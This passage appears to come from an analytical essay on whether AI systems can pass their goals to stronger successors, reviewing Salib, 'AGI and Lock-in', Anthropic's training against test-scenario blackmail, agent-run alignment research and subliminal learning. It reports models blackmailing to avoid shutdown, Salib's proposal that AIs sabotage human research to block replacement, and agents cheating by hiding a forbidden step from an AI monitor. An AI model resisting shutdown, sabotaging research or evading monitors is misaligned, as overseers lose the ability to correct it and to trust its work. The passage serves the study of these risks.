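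These figures are illustrative, but they show that small steps help a great deal only if the risk of each step falls faster than its size. Any fixed risk, such as a flaw in the training method, recurs at every step. Small steps also give the AI more chances to notice a problem and stop, which the table leaves out. That benefit depends on checking each model against the original goal, because a shift from bending to casting might be gradual enough for every model to approve of the next.

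### Competition between builders

Waiting is reasonable only if the AI has something to gain by it. Suppose it could achieve a fraction v of its goal without a successor, compared with what a faithful successor would achieve. If p is the chance that the successor is faithful, and an unfaithful one would achieve nothing, the AI should build when

p > v.

An AI that could achieve 60% of its goal alone should wait to build a successor until it is more than 60% confident that the successor would keep that goal. If a rival is about to build something that would leave the AI able to achieve only 5%, it should go ahead at any confidence above 5%. Competition can therefore make a risky handover reasonable, just as a dying founder may appoint an heir she only half trusts, but it doesn't make alignment any easier.

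Salib answers that AIs may be better than people at agreeing to wait. They might show one another their code, and identical copies could predict one another's decisions. The first few AIs capable of improving themselves would also have few parties to negotiate with. He also suggests that they might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, so that people couldn't build a stronger AI either.

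Showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it, which Salib acknowledges may be a hard problem for neural networks. A single developer could also break the agreement by ignoring it.

Salib also notes that developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, which he sees as another reason for an AI to obstruct progress. But an AI that can't prevent its replacement would have a v close to zero. It would have every reason to help build its successor and try to pass on its goals, whether or not its developers shared them.

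### Keeping the original

*AGI and Lock-in* starts from the weaknesses of human institutions, such as the ageing and death of leaders, and is much more optimistic that goals can last. The paper cites Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. It also cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, in which the average dictator would have held power only four years longer without ageing, so death may matter less than Caplan's examples suggest.

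AI systems don't have to age, and an institution can store exact copies of them in many places. It could therefore preserve its goal in an AI rather than a document. The founders could discuss hard cases with the AI at length before storing it, and later generations could restart it whenever they faced a new case. The court in the Buck case had only a will to interpret. A stored AI that knew Beryl Buck's wishes well could have told the court whether she would still have wanted all the money to go to Marin County once her gift had grown so large.

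The institution would still need working AIs that learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their goals. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several precautions. The institution could regularly reset these AIs to a version it has tested thoroughly. If a job requires long experience, AIs with less exposure to the work could supervise the experienced AI. For an important decision, the institution could restart several copies of the original AI, give each the evidence in a different order and see whether they agree.

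Majority voting can greatly reduce random errors. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, a majority of three will be wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of nine about 0.09%. Voting doesn't remove errors that the copies share, so the paper recommends giving them slightly different backgrounds.

It also suggests that working AIs don't need to fully understand a complicated goal. They could aim to do whatever the stored mind would want, and ask it when they are unsure. Supervisors would check whether each AI can predict the stored mind's answers and is motivated to follow them. This is easier than comparing two complete sets of values, because the stored mind can supply the right answer.

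### Exact copies and stronger successors

Many of these methods protect a goal by keeping the system that has it, so they are less useful to a principal who wants to hand over to a more capable system.

| Method | If the successor is an exact copy | If the successor is a new, stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Storage with error correction | Preserves the goal | Preserves the old system's goal, but doesn't transfer it |
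| Resetting to a tested version | Undoes drift | Restores the new system's own starting goal, which may be wrong |
| Voting among copies | Removes random errors | Leaves any error that all the copies learned in training |
| Consulting the original | Settles unclear cases | Still works if the original can understand the question |
| Testing in simulated situations | Works well | Still works, unless the new system recognises the tests |

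When AI systems train their successors, the methods that hold up best are consulting the original system and testing the successor. Human principals seldom have either option, since a dead founder can't answer questions and nobody can test an heir in a thousand simulated crises. But an older AI may not understand the consequences of a stronger one's plan, and may have to rely on the stronger one to explain them.

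*AGI and Lock-in* largely avoids this difficulty by assuming AI of roughly human ability. It also describes an institution powerful enough to prevent rivals from using unaligned AI, so the institution could use slow and expensive alignment methods. The paper expresses the most confidence about goals lasting on Earth, partly because such an institution could halt technological progress if necessary.

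The paper is therefore compatible with Salib's argument. An AI that refused to build a stronger successor could use these methods to keep its goal for a very long time, much as a founder with extra votes avoids the risks of a handover by staying in charge. Neither argument explains how to pass the goal to a more capable mind. The evidence on that question so far comes mainly from developers' attempts to instil values by training.

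### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this out of Claude. The researchers mostly trained older Claude models further and measured how often the models took a harmful option in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

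The obvious approach was to show the model thousands of similar situations in which an AI behaved well. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| AI behaves well in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI discussing its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
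| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples were ordinary conversations in which a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The AI had no decision of its own to make in these conversations, but the training carried over to tests where it had to decide for itself. The training also produced the best result on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour.

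The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had revised the advice in each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this revision, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

Training on situations like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, and its blackmail results differed little from those of Claude Opus 4.5, whose training drew on the newer methods. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

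Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories didn't involve blackmail. In a separate experiment, improvements of this kind survived a later stage of training that rewarded harmless behaviour. That is encouraging for goals that must outlast further training, but the researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

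A successor may know a principal's values without sharing them. The trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, and the gap remained even in Opus 4.5. A founder's daughter might recite the company's principles and still disagree with several of them.

What a model learns from examples also depends on what it learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. A principal who controls only the last stage of a successor's training may therefore get an unexpected result even from good examples.

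Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes Anthropic's experience less favourably, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that the best results of Kutasov and colleagues are not yet typical, which is consistent with their own account, since they found some methods that carried over well after trying others that didn't.

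Checking the successor may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who read a model's written reasoning to learn its goals will therefore have less of that reasoning to read, and Lindsey's team wants to examine the model's internal activity directly.

### AI agents as trainers

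AI agents can already do some of this training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results.

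The researchers measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for flattery) to 96% (for exploiting flaws in a reward). They also improved behaviour on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods proposed by experienced human researchers closed 20%. The humans couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, so the comparison favours the agents.

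In an experiment that came closer to successor alignment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had found a method that closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

This is good evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one's behaviour once somebody has defined good behaviour and built tests for it. The result covers only the ten problems, and Anthropic didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

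The agents also cheated in 2.4% of about 1,600 runs. Some resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, and others hid a forbidden step from the AI monitor that had to approve their code. The researchers excluded the runs in which they detected cheating. A principal who delegates training needs to check for cheating too, because a trainer that cheats could produce a successor that only scores well.

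The experiments don't show whether a trainer passes on its own goals. Humans chose the targets, and the rules forbade the agents from training a model to imitate them. Chen and colleagues measured how well the trained model learned those targets, but neither they nor Anthropic report whether any of Sonnet's own aims reached Opus. Published measurements of this seem scarce.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

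The closest evidence comes from experiments on imitation, in which one model learns from another's output. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
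2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked only when the teacher and student had the same starting model, or very closely matched ones. They gave a mathematical reason, which a simplified version can show. Let d be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jd. A small step of training the student to match those outputs moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and d is

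dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. The first step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. If the student began as a different model, d would no longer describe the difference between them, and the argument would fail.

The mathematics does not guarantee a large effect, and Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained small open models mostly with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the chance of naming a wolf was 8.9% before training. After training, it was 50% with a medium-sized addition, 21% with a smaller one and 10% with the largest. For the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

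The transfer also depended on context. The student had been trained on the numbers with a standard opening instruction identifying it as Qwen. When the researchers removed that instruction before asking about animals, the rate fell from 50% to 13%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of the training method. This explanation is convincing for the small models they studied, but it may not cover every case. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's much larger models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains them.

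Subliminal learning would be a poor way for an AI to pass on its goals deliberately, because it might work on a retrained version of the same model but would probably fail on a new design, where successor alignment is hardest. Developers still have reason to be careful when an AI writes training data for a closely related model, since removing every visible mention of a trait may not remove the trait's influence. Researchers could test this by giving a training agent a distinctive but harmless goal, having it train one related and one unrelated model for some other task, and checking both for that goal.
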